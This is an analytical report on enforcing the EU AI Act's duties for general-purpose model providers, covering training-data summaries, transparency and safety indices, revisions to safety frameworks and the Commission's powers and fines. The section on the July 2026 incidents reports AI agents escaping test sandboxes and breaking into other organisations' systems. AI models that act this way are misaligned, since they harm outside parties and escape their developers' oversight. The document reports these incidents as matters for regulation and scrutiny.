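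The team asked the four providers of labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus developers had replied by the time of writing, and they accepted the criticisms.

### What the scores can and cannot measure

The authors chose the weights themselves. They counted optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that went beyond the minimum, so a provider could meet every legal requirement and still lose marks. One person scored each summary and another checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but checking someone else's scores is a weaker method than having two people score separately.

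A summary can score highly without containing much information. The team left out checks that did not apply, and Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail. Apertus and SmolLM3 also had no crawling of their own to describe. These summaries therefore do not test the requirement to list scraped domains, which would be the hardest part for a company with a large crawler.

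The overall figures are also difficult to reproduce. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as the average of the section scores, but averaging the published section scores for usefulness gives about 70% for SmolLM3 instead of 86%, and about 83% for Bielik instead of 71%. That would put Bielik ahead of SmolLM3. Apertus would still be first and Phi-4 last by a wide margin.

The biggest limitation is that the usefulness score reflects only the authors' judgment of whether someone could find and understand the information. They acknowledge that no rightsholders, privacy groups or regulators took part, and they left for later work whether the information would help anyone with a real claim.

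### The summaries after enforcement began

Many more companies published summaries around 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that the team had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38, not 39 as the title states. The team judged that about 20 more models should have had one. The summaries typically received a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

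The post describes several recurring gaps:

- **Unnamed websites.** No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for the top domains.
- **Undated crawls.** Most providers said they used well-known collections such as Common Crawl without saying which version.
- **Unnamed crawlers.** Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify the programs they used to collect web pages.
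- **One document for several models.** Google covered whole families of models in a single summary, even where the models and their training differed considerably. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries within a family, and these often revealed important differences.
- **Vague wording.** Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft that it "may use" a given method to filter illegal content.
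- **Missing safeguards.** xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.
- **Hard-to-find documents.** OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports confusion about the scope of the domain list when the Commission released the template, so companies may have had some reason to be unsure which websites to list. But that can hardly explain why a company would omit the name of its own crawler or the version of a public dataset, since either takes only a few words.

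The team has since found more summaries, and AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. It gives grades for 64 of them and also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that the team could find. The table shows the results for six leading developers and the two small developers with the best grades.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged missing |
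|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |

Only 11 of the 64 graded summaries received an A or B for usefulness. Of those 11, only Adobe's summary for its Firefly image generator came from a very large company.

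Signing the Code of Practice does not seem to make much difference to whether providers publish summaries. Meta and xAI, which did not sign the transparency chapter, have no models on the list of those missing summaries, while Google, which did, has 14. But Google also releases more models, and some of those 14 may not need their own summary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might not need one either if OpenAI derived it from GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a summary. The August post raises this possibility but treats the two as separate models, since both are among the most advanced available.

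Coverage of Chinese developers has also improved. In August the team found only one Chinese company with a summary, MiniMax. The tally now includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's V4 has a D+ on both measures.

### What a reader can learn

Even a vague summary can contain facts that a company would not otherwise publish. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared 11 models from seven providers before enforcement began. The most revealing answers were about user data. OpenAI and Meta said they had trained on it, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they had not. The summaries also showed which models were trained on images, audio and video, and which were trained only on text.

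The size ranges were much less informative. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, which has only three billion parameters, all fell in the top range of more than 10 trillion tokens. Every provider ticked the box for public datasets, so that answer did not distinguish them either.

Maynard adds that nobody audits the answers. A "no" to the question about user data is only the company's word, although it could be fined for a false answer. There is no official register, so even finding out who has published a summary takes research. In the January study, Blankvoort and colleagues recommended that the AI Office host all the summaries on one website.

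Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detail might not be enough. Disclosures in California and the EU describe what is in a dataset but include little about why the developer put it there. For instance, a crawler needs rules for which pages to visit first and how to find new ones. Those rules can favour older, well-linked English-language sites, and none of the large developers discloses the rules its crawler uses. Orr also argues that companies write documentation afterwards as a tidy story, which hides the points at which someone could have objected.

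This argument is strong for researchers who study bias, and the 2024 blueprint similarly asked companies to explain their filtering. The argument matters less to a photographer who wants to know whether a company copied her website. She needs to look for her site on a list, and the developer's reasons would not help her do that.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The summaries cover only training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of public information. Stanford researchers lead the index, which scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose particular facts about how they built a model, what it can do, and how people use it. The researchers ask companies to submit reports, then score the companies and let them respond before publication.

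The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

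The fall from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, for three reasons:

- **Different companies.** The 2025 edition added xAI and Midjourney, with 14 points each, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, with roughly 30 each. Without those four, the average would be about 49, so the newcomers account for about half of the fall.
- **Different questions.** Wan and colleagues rewrote the criteria, with new ones on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and learn how people use them. The averages alone cannot show how much of the remaining fall this explains.
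- **Missing reports.** Every company scored in 2024 submitted a report, but six of the 13 did not in 2025. The researchers had to look for those companies' information themselves, with some help from AI agents.

Some of the decline is probably real. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by 5, and neither company submitted a report in 2025. But Meta's score fell by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, even though both submitted one. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs stopped publishing two figures, which no change in the criteria can explain. In 2024 it disclosed that training its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and at least 570,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three most open companies.

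The index provides little evidence of the AI Act's effect so far. Its scores were complete by October 2025, within three months of the duties starting, and it cannot count documents that companies give to the AI Office in confidence. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies. The index does show that before enforcement began, market pressure was not making most large developers more open about their data.

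### Rightsholders

Lawmakers intended the Article 53 summaries mainly for rightsholders, who have brought many lawsuits over training data. But no published claim or judgment appears to rely on such a summary.

Copyright claimants have succeeded without a training-content summary from the provider. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US copyright case. The company had not yet published a summary, so the claimants must have found their evidence elsewhere.

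The current summaries would have been of limited help anyway. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary does not list the domains it scraped. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources now involved in lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it read.

The missing Common Crawl version is a small omission, but it can matter a lot. Common Crawl releases its collections separately, and people can search them. If a developer named the version it used, a newspaper could search that version for its own articles. The newspaper would still not know whether the developer had filtered them out, but it would have a good reason to ask. Without the version, it would have to search many collections and could not tell which results were relevant.

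Crawler names are more immediately useful, because a publisher needs a crawler's name to block it in robots.txt. Publishers may already be using names they found in a summary, but there are no published examples of this, and many companies also list their crawlers elsewhere.

Open Future doubts that even complete summaries would let individuals enforce their rights. It suspects that the big developers all train on almost everything publicly available, so their lists of top domains would be nearly identical. Such lists would still be useful in debating whether AI companies should pay into a common fund, since that depends on what the industry as a whole uses.

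### Downstream providers

Model providers give their documentation to downstream providers privately, so outsiders cannot see how good it is or whether anyone reads it. The Commission has not published any complaint from a downstream provider about poor documentation, and no downstream provider has published an account of how the documents affected its choice of model.

The index offers some indirect evidence that business customers want this kind of information. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. A bank may ask detailed questions before it signs a contract for a model, which gives the seller a reason to have the answers ready. But these companies could be open for other reasons, and much of what they publish goes beyond what the Act requires.

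When a company builds on a model that has no summary, the company's own summary covers only part of the training. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model. Bielik's summary explains what SpeakLeash added, including legal and administrative texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. In January 2026 Mistral had published no summary, so readers could learn about the last stage of Bielik's training but almost nothing about the earlier ones.

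It may be too early to expect much from this group, because their strongest legal reason to use the documentation is to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. Until those rules apply, the firm with the applicant-screening tool does not have to prepare the compliance file in which the documentation would be most useful.

### Authorities

The best evidence that officials use the disclosures comes from cases where summaries are missing. In August, the Commission's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Because the summaries must be public, anyone can easily spot a missing one and tell the AI Office. The AI Accountability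 Lab is doing this by sharing its findings with the Office.

That is useful for enforcement, but it shows only that officials noticed information was missing. There is no public example of the AI Office learning something from a completed summary and acting on it. The same is true of data protection authorities, which could use the answers about user data to decide which companies to investigate. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists privacy watchdogs among the intended readers but gives no case of one using a summary.

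The technical documentation, which includes compute records, may be more useful to the AI Office than the summaries are. The Office would use the documentation in confidence, so the lack of public examples is very weak evidence that it hasn't used it. The lack of examples is stronger evidence that rightsholders haven't used the summaries, because lawsuits are usually public.

### Evidence that would settle the question

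The clearest evidence that the disclosures help rightsholders would be a court filing or licensing negotiation in which the claimant learned from a summary that a company had used its work. A publisher could also show that it had blocked a crawler it first heard of in a summary. For downstream providers, the clearest evidence would be a compliance file that cites the model's documentation, or a company that rejected a model because of what the documentation contained. The AI Office could help by reporting how often it requests technical documentation and how it uses what it receives, giving totals that don't name companies or reveal trade secrets.

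Researchers could already test whether a summary lets publishers tell if their articles were used. They could take a model whose training data is fully public, give its summary to a group of publishers, ask each to work out whether the developer had used its articles, and check the answers against the data. If most publishers got it wrong even with a summary graded A, the problem would be the template. If they got it right but could not reach any answer from OpenAI's or Google's summaries, the problem would be how those companies had filled in the template.

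## Do the systemic-risk duties change what developers do?

Since August 2025, several large developers have published fuller safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about serious incidents before they told the public. There is much less evidence that the duties have changed how companies test, secure or release their models. Most of that evidence would be in the Model Reports, which companies send to the AI Office in confidence.

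### Who signed

By 1 August 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had signed the Code's safety and security chapter, while Meta had declined (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but no Chinese developer. Many of the smaller companies on the list have no systemic-risk model, so its length is a poor guide to how many companies follow the chapter.

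Meta did not sign the Code but still has every duty in Article 55, so comparing it with the signatories can show what effect the Code adds, but not the effect of the law itself.

Safety frameworks are older than the duties. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and other companies followed after promising to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, and more than half of those frameworks were announced that year. The approaching EU rules may have encouraged some of the later ones, but developers had already accepted the basic idea voluntarily.

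### The frameworks in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of these documents. It scores 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap came from not adopting practices that some competitor already had.

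The criteria only partly overlap with the Code's requirements, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company met 18% of the Code. But the Code does cover some of the areas where companies scored lowest. The Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, yet no framework scored above 10% on finding unknown risks. It also requires criteria for acceptable risk, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

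Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a company can break its written commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

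### Scores after the duties began

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using 37 indicators and evidence available by 3 June 2026. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) came out two weeks before the EU duties began, so it provides a rough baseline for seven of the companies.

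| Company | Signed the safety chapter | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | No | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Average scores rose by 0.21 for the three companies that had not signed the Code and fell by 0.03 for the four signatories. The fall was entirely due to xAI, and the average for the other three signatories rose by 0.15. Signing the Code is one of the indicators, which should have raised the signatories' scores. The scores show no sign that signing has a large effect, but seven companies are too few to show that it makes no difference, and the institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and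 military use.

Mistral came last with 0.33 despite signing the whole Code, and the reviewers found no published framework. That does not prove a breach, because the Code does not always require publication. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Article 55 makes no such allowance for open models. Axios also cautions that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

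The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The reviewers still found gaps, including a lack of numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who can stop a release. They also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company had used the model widely in-house for some time.

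### What companies added and removed

A longer framework can still contain weaker commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared individual commitments across successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds the company. The table gives his results for six of the revisions that companies published in 2026. It omits others, such as Anthropic's version 3.1, which made only five material changes.

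| Framework | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, June 2026 version | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 121 |

In these six revisions, companies added about as many commitments as they weakened or removed. Of the changes to existing commitments, 72% were for the worse, compared with 78% in the earlier revisions that Zhu traced. Anthropic's version 3.0 accounts for almost half of the weakenings in the table. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, added the most commitments.

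Readers would have missed many of these changes. Across eight revisions that companies explained in prose or lists, a reader of the explanation could not have identified both the change and its direction for 64% of material changes. If a mention of the general topic is enough to count, the figure drops to 30%. Weakenings were harder to spot than improvements. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace. It later replaced this with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels.

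The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a changelog whenever they update their framework, explaining how and why it changed. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions, though it may have given one to the Office. Zhu argues that a general explanation would satisfy both the Code and California's SB 53, and that the law should require companies to list every material change.

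Claude models did the first round of coding for Zhu's figures and all the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disagreements himself. No other person coded the documents independently. Different models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether a company had fully announced them.

### Changes the law may have caused

The changes most likely to result from the duties are additions to developers' frameworks that match the new rules and appeared around the time the rules took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework, and Meta added provisions on loss of control. Manipulation and loss of control are two of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine. SB 53 also requires developers to cover internal use, so the EU was not the only possible influence.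 Meta did not sign the Code, which suggests that a company may change its framework to suit the law without signing.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework mainly because of California's SB 53, whose wording the framework follows closely. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into this framework, which complicates Zhu's count because he groups relocated commitments with weakened ones.

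Other changes work against the purpose of the duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition is the most obvious reason, though fear of fines for broken promises may have contributed. But the share of changes that weakened commitments was already high before SB 53 took effect, so there is little sign that the law made things worse.

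No company is publicly known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of Article 55, though delays could have happened privately. Anthropic chose to restrict its Mythos model in spring 2026. The best-known government intervention was made outside the EU rules. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic released a safeguarded successor to Mythos, Fable 5, that June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds.

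### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests.

The next day, Commission officials said both companies had told them privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no dates. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but outsiders cannot check whether either company met that deadline without knowing when it discovered the breach and when it told the Commission.

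This is some of the best evidence that the duties affect conduct. The companies went first to a regulator that could not yet fine them, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its incident. However, they might have briefed the Commission anyway, since the news was about to come out and enforcement would begin within days. The AI Office later judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

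The duties were less effective at preventing incidents. Both companies had signed the Code a year earlier, and its security measures include isolating models in sandboxes. Yet both companies, whose safety scores were among the highest, could not reliably contain their own models during tests. These failures do not prove that the duties are useless, because nobody can count the incidents that such measures prevented.

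### Whether the Act covers testing

It was unclear whether either company had broken the law. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That does not obviously describe a model that gets out of a laboratory test by accident.

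Article 55 and the Code both cover risks from a model's development. But the Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so if the Act exempts a test, the Commission probably cannot fine a company for breaking the Code during that test.

Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed that the Act extends that far.

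The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the models were already on the EU market. Its guidelines treat later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, so it could argue that Article 55 covers tests of a released model. The guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market. Both arguments would be harder to make for an experimental model that the company had only tested.

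Uncertainty about whether the exemption applies reduces the law's influence on developers. A company that expects the exemption to apply has less legal reason to spend money on containing its tests, even though tests of hacking ability are among the most dangerous things it does with a new model.

### Access to Mythos

A dispute earlier in 2026 showed how little the AI Office could inspect directly before its powers began. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and the company gave it only to selected technology and security firms. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which works outside the EU's rules, was the only public body that had tested the model directly.

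OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the offer and said a similar one would be an ideal outcome of the talks with Anthropic, but would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for access to Mythos.

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her office had analysed Mythos and found significant capabilities. The Office did not have access to the model, so it must have relied on what Anthropic and others told it. Sioli hoped that Anthropic would follow the Code if it released Mythos to the public.

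These facts don't show that Anthropic broke its duties. Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but not to give the regulator access, and the regulator's power to demand access began only in August. It is also unclear whether releasing Mythos to selected partners placed it on the EU market, which would determine when a Model Report was due. Still, nine months after the duties began to apply, what the Office could test depended on what each company was willing to share. OpenAI's offer may have owed more to its rivalry with Anthropic than to the law.

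### The problem of self-declarations

In November 2026, three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers also signed, including Stuart Russell, who graded companies for the AI Safety Index. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), their main criticism is that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, for example about training compute and evaluation results, and to enforce the rules fully.

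The criticism is accurate for most of the process. The company runs the evaluations, chooses its criteria for acceptable risk and writes the Model Report. The Code's outside evaluators are a partial check, but the company selects and often pays them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, because there is little public information and no standard audit.

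The European Commission says the AI Office has used technical compliance dialogues since August 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. It calls them its first tool of choice and planned to intensify them once its enforcement powers began. An official who has read several companies' reports can ask why one company tested a model for two days and another for four weeks. A rare public example of what the dialogues cover is the July 2026 discussion of clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when rivals do.

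The Commission's dialogues with companies cannot answer the whole criticism, because an official who questions a test result still relies on the company that produced it. The Commission has also not published an example of a company adding a safeguard or postponing a release because of a dialogue. It may have good reasons for confidentiality, but outsiders cannot tell whether the dialogues are useful supervision.

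### Evidence that would settle the matter

Having outsiders repeat the reported evaluations would be the best way to check companies' declarations. Suppose a company writes in its Model Report that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks. The AI Office could have an outside team run the tasks several times on the same version of the model, with the same tools and equally few safeguards. Scores between 10 and 14 would support the report. If the model consistently solved 25, the company would have to explain the difference.

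The team should then try to improve on the company's method. If better tools and prompts raised the score from 12 to 25, the company's report would have been truthful, but its evaluation would have been too weak to show what a skilled attacker could do. The Office would learn the most if it chose which evaluations to repeat and didn't tell companies in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

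A company might have run the same tests without the duties, so accurate reports would not prove that the duties had changed anything. To help assess their effect, the AI Office could publish yearly totals of the releases companies postponed, the safeguards they added and the evaluations they repeated after the office raised concerns. Companies' internal records could show whether they had already planned these steps.

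Researchers can do part of the work without confidential documents. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their scoring method fixed, so applying it to the 2026 frameworks would show whether the documents have improved since 2025. The AI Office could also compare the unredacted versions it receives, including any from companies that publish nothing.

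## Which duties can be enforced?

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, examine the model itself, order changes and impose fines. By 6 December it had publicly used only the first of these powers. A missing document is far easier to prove than a bad risk assessment, so most first-tier duties are easier to enforce, although some second-tier duties are easy to enforce too.

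### The Commission's powers

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Orrick, 2024). The table shows which powers cover both tiers.

| Power | Any general-purpose model | Systemic-risk models only |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The documents Article 53 requires, and anything else needed to check compliance | The documents Article 55 requires |
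| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | To check compliance, if the information received is insufficient | To investigate systemic risks at EU level |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Safeguards, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

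Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request information beyond the documents a provider already had to prepare. It could ask for a crawler's logs or the raw results of a safety test. The Commission must explain why it wants the information and set a deadline. Lawyers can respond on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the response is misleading.

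Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can then carry out the evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

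In spring 2026 the Commission spent months discussing Mythos with Anthropic without getting access to it. A provider that refused a formal request for access to a model on the EU market would now risk a fine. Finding independent evaluators may be harder than getting access, because many of the best-qualified testers work for developers. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must also consider any contracts with model providers in the previous 12 months.

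Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission order providers to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider has assessed its model's risks badly, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it can order new safeguards. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but a late summary would probably not meet that test.

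Providers of systemic-risk models can end a case early by offering safeguards, which the Commission can make legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies promise to change their conduct and so avoid a formal finding that they broke the law.

The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to people's health. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such interim measures, so a provider might dispute the power in court.

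### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine whether a company breaks the rules, ignores a required measure, withholds its model or gives a misleading answer. Christoph reports a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but the official text contains no such limit. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is therefore €300 million rather than €100 million, even if it refuses to cooperate in order to hide a breach.

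The two parts of the ceiling are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling is €15 million, which would exceed a year's revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The company can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. If the company challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

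The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The period starts again whenever the Commission takes a step such as sending a request for information, normally up to a limit of ten years. If a company never publishes its summary, the breach continues and the five-year period does not begin.

### What following the Code proves

Providers can rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" with the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, so a code is a way of presenting evidence. Some accounts, including one by LexisNexis, wrongly state that following a code gives a provider a "presumption of conformity".

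The difference could matter to the example firm with the 70-billion-parameter model, because the Code's form omits the evaluation results that Article 53 requires. If the Code created a presumption of compliance, the AI Office would have to show why a completed form was not enough. As the law stands, the Office can treat the form as evidence of what the firm documented and ask for the missing results.

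Breaking the Code is not automatically illegal, since the European Commission explains that the Code imposes no obligations of its own. If a signatory reported a serious cybersecurity breach after nine days instead of the Code's five, the Commission would still have to prove that nine days was an "undue delay" under Article 55. The missed deadline would be good evidence, because the company had agreed to it.

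The main benefit of signing the Code is lighter supervision. According to the European Commission, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code. Other providers have to explain their measures another way, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and model access. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also consider a company's commitments under the Code. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, and they could do either, depending on whether the company kept them.

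The original *Article 56* let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended it beyond its signatories. The amended *Article 56* omits this power, but the Commission can still write common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

### How the Commission could prove a breach

If the example firm released its 70-billion-parameter model in September 2026 without a training-content summary, a journalist could notice the omission by checking the firm's website. The Commission would have to establish that the model is general-purpose, that it is on the EU market and that no published summary covers it.

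None of these points should be difficult. The model's training compute is 63 times the indicative threshold, and the firm openly sells access to European customers. The firm could argue that the model shares a summary with another model, but then it would have to produce that summary. It could hardly deny negligence, because the template had been public for more than a year. The Commission could order the firm to publish a summary and fine it for the breach without seeing its internal records.

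A false summary is much harder to detect. The firm could scrape two million domains and list 200,000 of them, as the template requires, but leave out a pirate library that supplied more text than almost any other site. The published list would look complete, but an engineer who worked on the crawler would know about the omission and could tell the AI Office.

The Office could then request the crawler's logs, rank the domains by the amount of text the firm took from each, and compare the ranking with the published list. That would take time but little judgement, because a site that ranked near the top clearly belongs on the list. If the firm altered the logs before handing them over, it would commit another breach with the same maximum fine.

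Vague summaries fall between these cases. Anyone can see when a company has not listed the websites it scraped, and many have not. But a sentence such as "we used appropriate filters" may be true, and to decide whether it is "sufficiently detailed", the Office needs to know what the company did and how much it left out.

The firm's 120-billion-parameter successor model raises a different problem. Suppose the firm releases it in June 2027 after reporting that it solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the AI Office's experts then use better tools to get it to solve 25 of them.

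That does not yet prove a breach. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so the Commission would have to show that a competent tester would have used similar tools in June. The firm might reply that the tools came out in July, that it spent the 20 business days the Code suggests, or that a score of 25 would not have changed its decision. The Commission would need experts to answer each point, and the firm could find experts who disagreed.

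The Commission could order the provider to add safeguards even if it could not prove negligence. Under Article 93, this power depends on how serious the risk is, and the provider need not have done anything wrong. So the Commission may be able to make a model safer when it could not fine the provider.

Other second-tier duties are easier to enforce. The Commission can use dates and correspondence to prove that a provider failed to notify it of a model, refused access or never reported an incident. The maximum fine is the same for withholding test records as for inadequate testing, so the Commission could also fine a company for withholding them without having to prove that the tests were bad. A missing Model Report is less clear-cut, since only the Code requires one, not the Act.

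### Who can start a case

The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, and Article 89 lets it monitor whether providers follow the Act and any approved code. It also relies on others to report problems.

Downstream providers that complain must explain why they qualify and give the European Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings without a decision on a fine.

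But complaining could damage a company's relationship with its supplier. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, complainants must give their names, the accused company can gain access to the file, and the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing the file. A start-up whose only product runs on one developer's model might prefer not to complain.

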